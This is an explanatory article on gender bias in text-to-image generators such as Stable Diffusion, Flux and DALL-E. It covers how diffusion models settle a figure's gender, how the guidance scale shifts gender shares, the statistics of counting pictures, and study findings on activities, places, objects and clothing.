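# Gender stereotypes in image generation beyond occupations: activities, clothing, places and objects

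## How an image generator settles a gender the prompt does not state

Text-to-image generators turn a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Flux and DALL-E are among the most studied. People often ask them for a person without stating a gender. The picture usually suggests one anyway, because most drawn figures have a face, hair and clothes that most viewers will take for a man's or a woman's. Generators draw mostly women when asked for someone doing crafts and mostly men when asked for someone mowing a lawn, though neither prompt mentions gender.

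Those two examples come from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, one of the few large studies of everyday scenes. Most earlier research concentrated on occupations, partly because labour statistics record how many nurses or carpenters are women, so a researcher can check whether the pictures exaggerate the real imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues could match 365 of their 575 occupations to official US figures, but had no comparable figures for activities, places and objects.

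### From prompt to picture

The prompt "a person in a café reading a book" is neutral, meaning that it asks for a person without stating or directly implying a gender. The café and the book may still be cues, which are parts of a prompt, other than gender words, that change how often the person drawn looks like a man or a woman.

Most generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture until little of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy version and the caption. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how Stable Diffusion then generates a picture. A text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. The program fills a small grid with random noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid using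 the prompt's numbers, and the program removes part of it. These two steps repeat, often about fifty times, and a decoder then expands the cleaned grid into a full-size picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this use of a compressed grid instead of pixels, which greatly reduced the computation such models need.

No step in this sequence picks a gender, so *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) investigates where one emerges. The researchers had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used an automatic classifier to label each one as a man or a woman. They then tested how well a simple statistical model could predict that label from the network's internal activity at each layer and step. From about step 15, the predictions were clearly better than guessing.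 They were more accurate after self-attention layers, which connect patches of the picture to one another, than after cross-attention layers, which connect patches to words.

Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise holds hints, such as a patch that could become long hair and another that could become lipstick, and that self-attention combines them into one consistent person. An experiment supports this. For each batch of pictures, they nudged the model's internal activity toward a randomly chosen gender, then measured how far the results were from an even split. The distance was 0.564 without a nudge, 0.365 with a nudge after cross-attention and 0.085 with a nudge after self-attention. For two genders, those distances correspond to splits of roughly 90 to 10, 76 to 24 and 56 to 44.

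The gender also seems to settle within a narrow range of steps. *Critical windows* (2024) reports a test that involved adding noise to 200 finished Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits of laboratory technicians and then denoising them again. With noise up to step 80, the person kept the same gender in over 80% of cases. With noise up to step 84, that share fell to roughly half.

For a given prompt, the starting noise determines whether the picture shows a woman, and the prompt determines what fraction of all possible starting noises produce one. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt's bias in this way, as an average over many random noises. One picture of a woman reading in a café therefore provides very little evidence of the prompt's bias.

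The odds of each gender depend on the whole prompt. Zaleska and colleagues argue that cross-attention stays neutral when the prompt has no gender word. That may be nearly right for "a photo of a person", but it is hard to accept for a prompt that names a hobby, because the text encoder can already associate the hobby with a gender. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on text alone. For each activity, it checked whether the encoded sentence "a person is doing X" was closer to the version with the stereotypically expected gender or the one with the other gender. In the CLIP encoder that early Stable Diffusion releases use, the expected gender was closer for 83% of stereotyped activities and 60% of activities taken from web captions, compared with 50% by chance. Abdollahi and colleagues chose activities because they were lopsided by gender, and probably no more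 than about fifty in all, so the result shows that an encoder can carry such associations but not how common they are.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares prompts that differ only in the gender word and finds that the neutral version is closer to the masculine one from the text encoding onward. This fits the male default, the tendency to draw men when nothing in the prompt suggests a gender. Many commercial products also use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it is encoded, which can add gender cues.

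### Guidance changes the odds

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way to make pictures follow their prompts more closely, at some cost in variety. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

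The number w is the guidance scale, which the user can often set. At 0 the prompt has no effect. At 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it pushes further away from what the network would have drawn unprompted. (Some papers, including that of Plitsis and colleagues, count w from one lower, so that their 6.5 equals 7.5 here.)

Guidance can reduce the variety in a model's pictures, including variety in gender. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which guidance multiplies a picture's probability without the prompt by a measure of how well the prompt fits the picture, with that measure raised to the power w. If a model draws men and women equally often when unprompted, and the café prompt fits its women and its men in the ratio 2 to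 3, the model draws 40% women at w = 1. At w = 3, with the same prompt, the ratio becomes 8 to 27 and the share of women falls to 23%.

Real generators also show this drift, though less regularly. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's lowest and highest percentage of women averaged 15.9 points. The drift favoured men, because stronger guidance raised the percentage of women only for occupations that already yielded more than about 63% women at low guidance, and lowered it for the others. On Stable Diffusion 3, the threshold was 61%.

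Kim and colleagues trace the lopsidedness to the empty prompt. If a model leans toward women when given an empty prompt, subtracting that prediction pushes the result toward men. When they shifted the empty prompt toward "male" to cancel that lean, the tipping points moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3, which is good evidence for this explanation. They tested only occupations in this experiment, but the mechanism isn't specific to jobs, so a café prompt that yields 55% women at low guidance should also produce more men as guidance increases.

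Girrbach and colleagues ran five generators at the settings their makers recommend, which range from 0 for Flux-Schnell to 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Some of the differences between those models may therefore come from the setting rather than from their training.

### Counting pictures

The usual measure is the female share, which is the number of pictures judged to show women divided by the number judged to show women or men. Suppose the café prompt gives 200 pictures, and 20 of them show nobody or a figure too blurred to classify. If 72 of the remaining 180 show women and 108 show men, the female share is 72/180, or 40%.

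A second batch would give a slightly different number. For n pictures and a true share p, about 95% of batches give a share within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true one. If the true share is 50%, that margin is plus or minus 7 percentage points with 200 pictures and 31 with 10, so six women out of ten pictures is compatible with a true share from about 30% to 90%. Girrbach and colleagues observe that most earlier studies made no more than 20 pictures per prompt, and even 20 pictures leave a margin of up to 22 points. They made 200 per prompt for each generator and dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable pictures, which keeps the margin below about 10 points.

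A difference between two prompts is less certain than a single share because both shares vary by chance. With 200 pictures each, a gap of less than about 10 points between the café and another place, such as a library, could be luck. Rahman and colleagues use a more cautious bound that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It gives plus or minus 9.6 points for 200 pictures at one guidance scale, and 11.5 if the claim has to hold at five scales at once. Testing many prompts also produces some large deviations by chance. If all 3,217 prompts in the Girrbach study had a true share of exactly 50%, around 160 of them would still be off by more than 7 points with any one generator. A surprising result for one prompt is therefore less reliable than the same result across a group of related prompts.

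### From cue to gender, or from gender to cue

The female share suits experiments that put a cue in the prompt and count the genders in the images. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead write "a man" or "a woman" into the prompt, add a scene such as sitting at a table, and count which of 15 garments and accessories appear. Three annotators per item answer questions such as "Do you see a person in a dress?", and the majority decides. The annotators' agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues chose this design, which doesn't require anyone to guess a gender, because they believe nobody should determine a person's gender from appearance alone.

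How often a generator shows women with a given detail, such as a dress, and how often it shows a person with that detail as a woman are separate measurements, and neither can be inferred from the other. If a generator puts 10% of women and no men in dresses, few of its images for "a woman" will include a dress, but its images for "a person in a dress" could well all show women.

Even that conversion assumes that the generator treats a stated gender and an unstated one alike, and some evidence suggests it does not. Zaleska and colleagues trained a classifier on the generator's internal activity to distinguish men produced by the prompt "a photo of a man" from men produced by "a photo of a person". It classified 62% of new cases correctly, and 71% in the equivalent test for women, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap is modest, but it is a reason to test each direction separately.

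### Who judges the figure

A study can record only the perceived gender of a drawn figure, because the figure has no identity to ask about. Perceived gender is the gender that a human or automatic judge assigns to the figure from its looks.

Most studies give the judge only two genders to choose from. Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the options, and their classifier chose it for 332 of about 5.7 million detected figures, too few to analyse. The low count probably reflects the classifier as much as the pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) gives another reason for using only two genders: inferring a non-binary gender from appearance alone risks misrepresenting the group. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the gender into their prompts, also used only "a man" and "a woman".

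Girrbach and colleagues had millions of pictures, too many to label by hand, so they automated the work. One program finds each person and cuts out the rectangle around them. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then classifies the person in the cutout as female, male or unclear. They discarded pictures that contained both a man and a woman, and about 300,000 more in which nobody's gender was recognisable. The model's labels matched human labels on 228 of 229 single-person images from VisoGender, an existing collection, but this check did not cover generated pictures.

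Cropping removes the kitchen or garage but leaves the apron and the drill. This is a problem for research on clothing and objects, because the cue being tested can itself influence the gender label. If a classifier labels every ambiguous figure in a skirt as a woman, the female share for skirts reflects the classifier's behavior as well as the generator's. Kim and colleagues, *Critical windows* and *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* all use CLIP to label gender, and the last of these points out that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too. If CLIP associates knitting with women, that association could make the generator more likely to draw a woman and the classifier more likely to label an ambiguous figure as one.

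Abdollahi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether stereotypes mislead such judges. They used DALL-E 3 to make about 5,500 pictures of men and women doing gender-typed activities. Twelve models that, like CLIP, score how well a picture matches a caption then had to pick the right caption out of two. The headline result, an average drop in accuracy of 13.2%, applies to pictures that show both a man and a woman, where the captions differ in who is doing the activity. Accuracy on these averaged above 60% when the expected gender was doing the activity and below 50% when the other gender was.

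The gap disappeared when the picture showed only one person. The models then chose the right gender about 80% of the time, whether or not the person fitted the stereotype. The study documents the models' confusion about who is performing the action. A pipeline that crops each figure and discards pictures that include both men and women mostly avoids this problem.

An accuracy of 80% still means one error in five. If these errors affect women and men equally, they understate a stereotype rather than create one. For example, a prompt with a true female share of 10% would be measured at 26%. Errors that followed the stereotype would exaggerate it, but the one-person test shows no sign of them for activities. The effect of clothing is less certain, because Abdollahi and colleagues varied the clothing in their pictures but did not test it separately. They leave open whether gendered clothing influences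 these models more than physical features do.

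## Activities, places and objects tested with 3,217 neutral prompts

Girrbach and colleagues wanted to know how image generators depict ordinary life, so most of their 3,217 neutral prompts are not about work. They wrote 1,405 prompts about activities, 737 about places and 500 about common objects, and added 575 about occupations for comparison. The activities are things that crowd workers in the United States reported doing, and the places come from a database of scenes. The researchers used five wordings of "a person" so that the results would not depend on a single phrase.

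Five openly available models, two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, each generated 200 images per prompt, for a total of 3,217,000. Filtering left 2,293,295 images (71%), an average of 143 per prompt and model. At that average, the female share for a single prompt and model has a chance error of about 8 percentage points either way.

Most of the study's conclusions concern groups of prompts with similar meanings, whose female shares Girrbach and colleagues averaged. Ten prompts produce roughly 7,000 pictures across five models, so the chance error is little more than one percentage point. The choice of prompts in a group therefore affects its average far more than chance does. The table gives the averages for some of these groups.

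| Group of prompts | Kind of cue | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| Baby care | activity | 88% |
| Crafting | activity | 85% |
| Shopping | activity | 83% |
| Intimate wear | object | 83% |
| Jewellery | object | 77% |
| School | place | 68% |
| Childcare | place | 60% |
| Student living | place | 55% |
| Retail | place | 55% |
| Making money | activity | 24% |
| Metal objects | object | 21% |
| Gaming | activity | 9% |
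| Car maintenance | activity | 8% |
| Mowing | activity | 3% |
| Football | activity | 2% |

### Activities and housework

The female share varies most among activities, and the most male-skewed activities are more extreme than the most female-skewed ones. Ten pictures from a prompt with a female share of 88% have a 72% chance of including at least one man, while ten from a prompt with a share of 2% have an 18% chance of including at least one woman.

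The models link gender to spending and earning money even when the prompts name no profession. The people shown are 83% women for shopping but only about 24% women for making money.

The researchers used Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to pick 105 household chores out of the activities, then regrouped those chores. Women appeared in 68% of the pictures of laundry and 66% of those of washing dishes, but only 5% of those of outside work. The pictures followed the traditional division of housework both indoors and outdoors, but much more strongly outdoors.

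Mowing has a female share of 3% in the main analysis and 15% in the analysis of chores. Both analyses use the same pictures, but grouping 105 chores produces different groups from grouping 1,405 activities, and each figure is an average over the prompts in a group. One unusual prompt can account for the difference in a small group. For example, four prompts at 3% and one at 63% average 15%. Both figures support the conclusion that the models mostly draw men mowing, but neither is precise enough to compare with, say, the 8% for car maintenance.

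Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) reported an earlier, more extreme result for housework in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They gave an early Stable Diffusion model prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", and "a person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features. They were looking for striking cases to draw attention to the problem, so their result shows that a prompt about a household task can produce no pictures of men, but not how typical that is. The laundry and dishes figures suggest that it is not typical of newer models, though the newer prompts also differed in not asking for a close-up of a face.

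Bianchi and colleagues also tested objects, but those results concern nationality and wealth, not gender. For example, a "front door" looked North American, and "an Ethiopian man and his car" produced an image of poverty, while the American version did not. The Girrbach study had little earlier research on gender and objects to draw on.

### Places and objects

Places lean strongly toward men. The only groups that lean toward women are school, childcare, student living and retail, two of them only slightly. Retail leans toward women because of fashion shops, so its figure is a poor guide to shops in general.

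A prompt that names only a place doesn't specify what the person is doing there. Someone in a school could be a pupil, a teacher or a parent, and the generator has to depict one of them. Some place prompts may therefore work as occupation prompts. If a model fills a childcare centre with its staff, the 60% female share reflects the gender it associates with childcare workers as much as the gender it associates with the place. Separating these explanations would require a record of what the people in the pictures are doing, in addition to the female share.

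Objects have a milder effect, with female shares most often near 40% and fewer prompts at the extremes. A lean of that size is hard to notice in everyday use, because a set of ten pictures at a true share of 40% will contain more women than men about one time in six. Musical instruments as a group lean toward men, but the flute and the violin do so less than the others.

Intimate wear and jewellery, the two object groups with the most women (83% and 77%), also have the least reliable gender labels. Because people wear these items, a bra or necklace stays in the cropped figure and can sway the classifier. This probably inflates both percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for them entirely.

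Generators given object prompts may also draw the object without a recognisable person. In a smaller experiment by Plitsis and colleagues, a language model wrote prompts about a person with an object, and only 10% of the resulting pictures received a gender label, compared with 70% for prompts about activities. Girrbach and colleagues dropped prompts with too few usable pictures, so their object results cover only objects that the models tend to draw with a recognisable person.

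### How the filtering affects the shares

The filtering removed 923,705 pictures, including all those that showed men and women together.

Removing the mixed pictures allows each remaining picture to be counted as either female or male, but it also exaggerates gender imbalances. Suppose that each person in a scene has a 40% chance of being a woman, independently of the others. With one person per picture, the female share is 40%. With two people, 16% of pictures show two women, 36% show two men, and the rest are mixed and therefore removed. The female share among the remaining pictures is 16/52, or 31%. With three people per picture, it falls to 23%. Likewise, if each person is more likely to be a woman than a man, removing mixed pictures raises the female share.

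This could matter a good deal, since the detector found almost two figures per picture on average. Football is a likely example. If every football picture showed two players whose genders were independent, a measured share of 2% would mean that 12.5% of the players were women, which is still very few but about six times the measured share. Genders within a generated group probably aren't independent, since a generator may draw an all-male team or a couple with one man and one woman, so the size of the distortion is uncertain. It should be largest for places and activities that attract crowds, and it may partly explain why places lean so strongly male.

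The filter can also skew results for the few activity prompts that contain a gendered word such as "son". It removes a picture of a mother with her son, because both genders appear, but keeps one of a father with his son. Such a prompt could get a female share near zero even if the generator drew mothers and fathers equally often. These prompts won't change the overall findings, but they could distort the results for a small group of prompts about family life.

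Errors in the gender labels matter mainly when a measured share is close to 0% or 100%. The classifier made one mistake on its test photographs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%, so a measured share of 2% or 3% is hard to distinguish from zero.

Independent work supports the general method. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, labelled 6,000 generated pictures by hand and compared seven automatic methods with the human labels. The best approach detected a face first and then used a vision-language model to judge the gender. Girrbach and colleagues follow a similar order, but they detect whole people instead of faces, so they keep some figures whose faces are hidden.

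Lyu and colleagues also show that filtering pictures can distort measurements of bias. One method used CLIP and discarded every picture for which its confidence was below 90%. This removed 80.9% of the pictures that people could label without trouble, and it overestimated one generator's bias by 26.95%. Part of the overestimate may be due to chance, because their bias score tends to rise when there are fewer pictures per prompt. The score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divided by their sum. A generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would average about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four. The female share doesn't have this problem, because chance errors toward men and toward women cancel out in an average.

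### Why occupations are more lopsided

Girrbach and colleagues found that gender shares were far more polarised for occupations than for activities, places or objects. Many occupation prompts produce images of almost only men or almost only women.

Occupation prompts also had the highest bias scores in a set of hand-labelled pictures. Lyu and colleagues used 40 occupations, 30 personality traits, 10 activities, 10 objects and 10 places, and made 20 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two people labelled the pictures, with an agreement of 0.86. Every prompt had the same number of pictures, so chance inflates the scores of all five categories in much the same way and is unlikely to explain the difference. However, ten prompts per category are too few to say much about how activities, objects and places compare.

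One plausible reason for the difference is that a job title describes the person, while the name of an object or place describes only their surroundings. A cup can belong to anyone, so mentioning one in a prompt is unlikely to shift the images toward men or women. Activities fall in between. "Mowing the lawn" describes the person almost as much as a job title does, and its female share is correspondingly extreme.

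Cooking allows a more direct comparison, because it is both a household task and a profession. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, tested 30 prompts, of which 29 named an occupation and one was "a person cooking in the kitchen". They reported making 50 pictures per prompt with each model and sorted them by hand. On Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade and Meta's Emu, the kitchen prompt gave more women than men, while "a chef" gave mostly men. (They also tested DALL-E 3, but it rewrites prompts before drawing, which makes its results hard to compare.)

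The chef result is much firmer than the kitchen result, which clearly leans toward women on only one of the three models. Hammad and Sowah report p-values, which here give the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the true share were 50%. For the chef, the p-value is below 0.001 on every model. For the kitchen, it is below 0.001 on Stable Diffusion XL, but 0.057 on Emu and 0.484 on Stable Cascade. Those last two values match splits of 60 to 40 and 54 to 46 in 100 pictures. With 50 pictures, the same percentages would give p-values of about 0.20 and 0.67.

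Two prompts about cooking can produce images that skew toward opposite genders. A researcher who tested only "a chef" would conclude that these models associate cooking with men. Comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the job title, though, because "a chef" also suggests a uniform and a restaurant, while "cooking in the kitchen" suggests a home.

### Do the models draw men by default?

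Most of these prompts contain some cue, so an average over them depends on which cues the researchers included. This makes it hard to tell whether the lean toward men in places and the peak near 40% for objects reflect a male default, as they appear to. The activities came from Americans, so lawn mowing and football are well represented. A list from another country, or one weighted by how often people request pictures of each activity, could have a different average. The shares for particular groups are safer evidence than any overall figure.

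A prompt with no setting is a better test of the default, and here the evidence points partly the other way. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked three generators for a "color portrait photograph of a person" in March and April 2025. Their preregistered prediction was that most of the pictures would show men, but 141 of 192 (73%) showed women. The female share was 87.5% on Stable Diffusion XL, 84.4% on Midjourney and 48.4% on DALL-E 3. With 64 pictures per generator, the female majorities on Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney are far too large to be due to chance.

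Weinmann and colleagues suggest that companies may have overcorrected for earlier bias, and cite OpenAI's announcement of measures to address it. That explanation doesn't fit the pattern very well, because OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was the only generator with a nearly even gender split, and Stable Diffusion XL leaned the most toward women.

The result for Stable Diffusion XL is particularly hard to reconcile with a fixed default gender. Lyu and colleagues found that all three of their models drew more men than women, and that Stable Diffusion XL was the most biased. Seventy of their 100 prompts named an occupation or a personality trait, which may account for much of that result. They also asked for "a photo of one real person", while Weinmann and colleagues asked for a portrait, and "portrait" may itself be a cue for a woman. Changing only that word on a single model would test this directly. Until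 then, it seems better to say that these models often lean toward men in everyday scenes than that they draw men whenever the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

It is also unclear how far a prompt's gender lean carries over from one image generator to another. Girrbach and colleagues found high agreement among their five models about which prompts yield women and which yield men, but those models come from only two families, Flux and Stable Diffusion, so the five results are not independent. Lyu and colleagues tested three models and found that about 40% of prompts leaned in different directions on different models.

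Some of that disagreement is due to small samples. If a prompt had a true female share of 40% on all three models, samples of 20 pictures from each would still lean in opposite directions about a third of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because 40 of the 100 prompts named occupations, and a strongly lopsided prompt should rarely change direction by luck. The models seem to agree on the most stereotyped prompts and differ more on those near the middle, which would include many objects.

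Plitsis and colleagues first had a language model write everyday prompts without steering. The resulting pictures showed men and women equally often for activities, and slightly more men than women for places (44% against 36%). The researchers then searched for prompts that would push the pictures toward one gender. For activities, the prompts meant to produce men gave 73% men and 7% women, while those meant to produce women gave only 52% women and 48% men. Places and general contexts were also easier to push toward men. Objects were easier to push toward women, with prompts meant to produce women giving 70% women and 20% men, and those meant to produce men giving 54% men and 26% women.

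The prompts that favoured women also read less naturally. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. In all four categories, the prompts found in the search for women had more than twice the perplexity of those found in the search for men. For activities and places at least, this suggests that a user writing ordinary English is more likely to write a prompt that strongly favours men than one that strongly favours women, even where the average prompt is close to balanced.

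## Clothing in pictures of men and women

When a prompt names a necklace or a bra, the item usually appears in the picture and can influence whoever judges the figure's gender. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the gender in the prompt and counting the clothes in the pictures. Their 2023 audit was the first detailed measurement of the clothing in generated images of men and women. They made their DALL-E 2 pictures in November 2022, so the results for particular models are out of date, but few later studies have examined clothing as closely.

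### Counting garments instead of genders

Zhang and colleagues objected in principle to judging gender from looks, and also noted that automatic classifiers perform poorly on transgender people. Whether a figure is wearing a tie is a more concrete question, and an annotator can answer it without deciding the figure's gender.

Newer generators have probably made the classification easier. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) describes hand-labelling 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six recent models, including Flux and Qwen, and finding no androgynous figures. This reduces the concern about accuracy but does not answer the objection in principle. It also doesn't show how much the labels depended on clothes.

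Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that combined "a man" or "a woman" with 16 everyday contexts from photo captions, such as riding a bike, lying on a couch or holding an umbrella. They looked for 15 common, visible items that are not specific to one context: boots, slippers, jeans, shorts, slacks, dresses, skirts, suits, shirts, uniforms, jackets, hats, ties, masks and gloves.

The neutral setting measures which clothes a generator adds without being asked. Its prompts state a gender but mention no clothing ("a man sitting at a table"), and annotators check each picture for all 15 items. The explicit setting measures how reliably a generator can combine a given gender with a given garment. Its prompts also name one item ("a man in boots standing on a skateboard"), and annotators check for that item alone.

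Each generator made five pictures per prompt, so every frequency comes from 80 pictures for "a woman" or 80 for "a man". The calculation is short:

difference for a garment = frequency with "a woman" − frequency with "a man"

score = average of the 15 differences, ignoring their signs

Suppose there were only three garments. Dresses appear in 10% of the women's pictures and none of the men's, ties in 2% of the women's and 8% of the men's, and hats in 15% and 13%. The differences are +0.10, −0.06 and +0.02. The score averages their sizes, ignoring the signs, which gives (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.02)/3 = 0.06. With the signs included, the dresses and ties would partly cancel out and the average would be only 0.02.

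A score of 0 means that men and women were dressed alike in the generated images. Zhang and colleagues call a higher score a difference rather than a bias, because they don't assume that every garment should be equally common on both.

### What three generators drew

The audit covered DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CogView2, an openly available model that builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes instead of by removing noise. The table shows the differences for nine of the items, in percentage points. A plus sign means the item appeared more often with "a woman".

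| Item | CogView2, neutral | DALL-E 2, neutral | Stable Diffusion, neutral | CogView2, explicit | DALL-E 2, explicit | Stable Diffusion, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dress | +14 | +4 | +9 | +64 | +88 | +64 |
| Skirt | +5 | +5 | +5 | +50 | +19 | +16 |
| Boots | 0 | +1 | +3 | +14 | +7 | +9 |
| Jeans | +1 | +10 | −9 | +10 | −3 | −1 |
| Slacks | −2 | −10 | −14 | −5 | −18 | −15 |
| Shirt | −2 | −19 | −14 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
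| Suit | 0 | −4 | −16 | −30 | −1 | −16 |
| Jacket | −6 | −5 | −8 | −14 | −1 | −1 |
| Tie | −1 | −1 | −7 | −19 | −6 | −35 |
| Score, all 15 items | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

When the prompt mentioned no clothes, most differences between men and women were modest. With 80 pictures for each gender, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points for an item that appears in 10% of pictures, and up to about 13 points for one that appears in 25%. The differences for dresses on CogView2 and for suits, shirts and slacks on Stable Diffusion are larger than that. Jeans appeared more often on women in DALL-E 2 but more often on men in Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is due to different training data, but neither difference is clearly larger than chance could produce.

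Chance also inflates the overall score, because an accidental difference in either direction raises it. By a rough calculation from the published frequencies, a generator that dressed men and women identically would still score between 0.02 and 0.03 in the neutral setting. CogView2's 0.02 is therefore no evidence of any overall difference, even though its dresses appeared only on women. Zhang and colleagues instead discount that low score because CogView2's pictures were poorer and contained fewer recognisable garments in which a difference could appear.

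Naming the garment in the prompt made most differences between men and women larger. All three generators usually failed to put men in dresses. DALL-E 2 drew the dress in 99% of pictures for "a woman in a dress" and 11% for "a man in a dress", while the figures for Stable Diffusion were 91% and 28%. Results for men in skirts varied more. CogView2 drew the skirt in only 14% of pictures, compared with 74% for Stable Diffusion and 79% for DALL-E 2, which never drew a man in a skirt when the prompt didn't mention one. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion can therefore draw men in some clothes associated with women, even though they usually fail with dresses.

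DALL-E 2 had the lowest score in the explicit setting, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it presented the genders most alike. Its score is reliably lower than CogView2's, but the difference from Stable Diffusion (0.12 against 0.14) is small enough to be chance. About half of DALL-E 2's total comes from dresses. Without them, its score would be roughly 0.06, against 0.10 for Stable Diffusion and 0.15 for CogView2. DALL-E 2 also drew the requested item in about 90% of pictures overall, so for most garments there could be little difference between men and women. OpenAI may have filtered or diversified the pictures its service returned, in which case the score reflects the product more than the underlying model.

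The annotators disagreed about some garments. Some counted a T-shirt as a shirt and others didn't, which makes the shirt results hard to interpret. The differences were spread fairly evenly over the 16 contexts, so they don't depend on one or two odd scenes.

Other counts from the same period show the same pattern for the main garments. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) looked for the same 15 items in pictures of people at work, using prompts such as "a woman who works as a pilot" for 83 occupations. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, suits appeared in 35% of the pictures of men and 19% of those of women, ties in 20% and 0%, and skirts in 0% and 7%. The differences were in the same directions for two other models, Karlo and minDALL-E.

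Cho and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect the clothes, and it agreed with a human expert about 92% of the time. An 8% error rate could be too high for measuring something as rare as these skirts. The model reported no skirts on men, which suggests that it seldom reported skirts that weren't there, but it could also have reported none because it tended to miss skirts on men.

*Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (Mannering, 2023) used vaguer prompts, such as "a man holding an item", and ran an object detector on 1,000 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures. The detector found 38 ties and 7 handbags in the pictures from male prompts, and 5 ties and 25 handbags in those from female prompts. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* extends the pattern to less common clothes. Suspenders, fedoras and bow ties are at the masculine end of its scale, and veils, bikinis and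 shawls are at the feminine end.

### Replacing the annotators

Paying three people to check every garment is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic check using CLIP, which represents pictures and sentences as numbers in a shared space. For each garment, they trained a simple classifier on 96 sentences, half of which mentioned the garment, and then applied it to pictures, without needing any labelled photographs.

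Given one picture with a garment and one without, the classifiers scored the one with the garment higher 87% of the time on CogView2, 89% on Stable Diffusion and 95% on DALL-E 2, averaged over the 15 items. They also ranked the six overall scores in the table in the same order as the annotators did. A simpler measure based on CLIP similarity matched the annotators' order for only 11 of the 15 possible pairs of scores.

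The automatic version is less reliable for comparing garments. In the explicit setting, it ordered about 87% of garment pairs correctly on CogView2 but only about 62% on DALL-E 2. Guessing would give 50%. Many of DALL-E 2's differences are only a point or two, so there was little real ranking among the garments to detect.

Counting garments avoids classifying gender, but gender associations can still have some effect on an automatic count. One of the simpler CLIP measures scored pictures of women in jeans and men in jeans differently, and the difference was about a third as large as that between pictures with and without jeans. With the trained classifiers, it was about an eighth as large.

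### When a garment becomes a cue

For pictures that already exist, Bayes' rule converts a garment's frequencies among women and men into the share of women among its wearers:

share of women among wearers = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the female share of all the pictures, a is the share of women wearing the garment, and b is the share of men wearing it. If 40% of 1,000 pictures show women, and 20% of the women and 1% of the men wear skirts, then 80 women and 6 men wear skirts, so 93% of the wearers are women. A skirt is therefore strong evidence that the figure is a woman, even though most of the women aren't wearing skirts and most of the pictures show men.

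This calculation depends on the ratio between the two frequencies, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the difference. These measures can rank garments in opposite orders. In Stable Diffusion's neutral pictures, jackets appeared on 31% of women and 39% of men, a difference of 8 points, and skirts on 6% and 1%, a difference of 5. If 40% of the people pictured were women, women would be 35% of the jacket wearers but 80% of the skirt wearers. The jacket hardly changes the odds, despite its larger difference. However, the 80% is very uncertain because only about five women and one man were pictured in skirts.

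A frequency of zero also needs careful interpretation. DALL-E 2 put about three of its 80 women in dresses and none of its 80 men, but this doesn't show that it puts only women in dresses. Zero in 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4% for men, about the same as the rate observed for women. The neutral pictures alone therefore can't establish whether DALL-E 2 treats a dress as feminine, but the explicit setting does.

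### Why naming the garment changes the sum

Bayes' rule applies when someone selects the pictures that contain a skirt from a set generated without mentioning skirts. A prompt for "a person in a skirt" produces a new set of pictures, which may have a different mix of men and women. The text encoder learns its associations with the word "skirt" from captions, and people may mention a skirt in a caption for different reasons than they wear one. Guidance can then shift the mix further.

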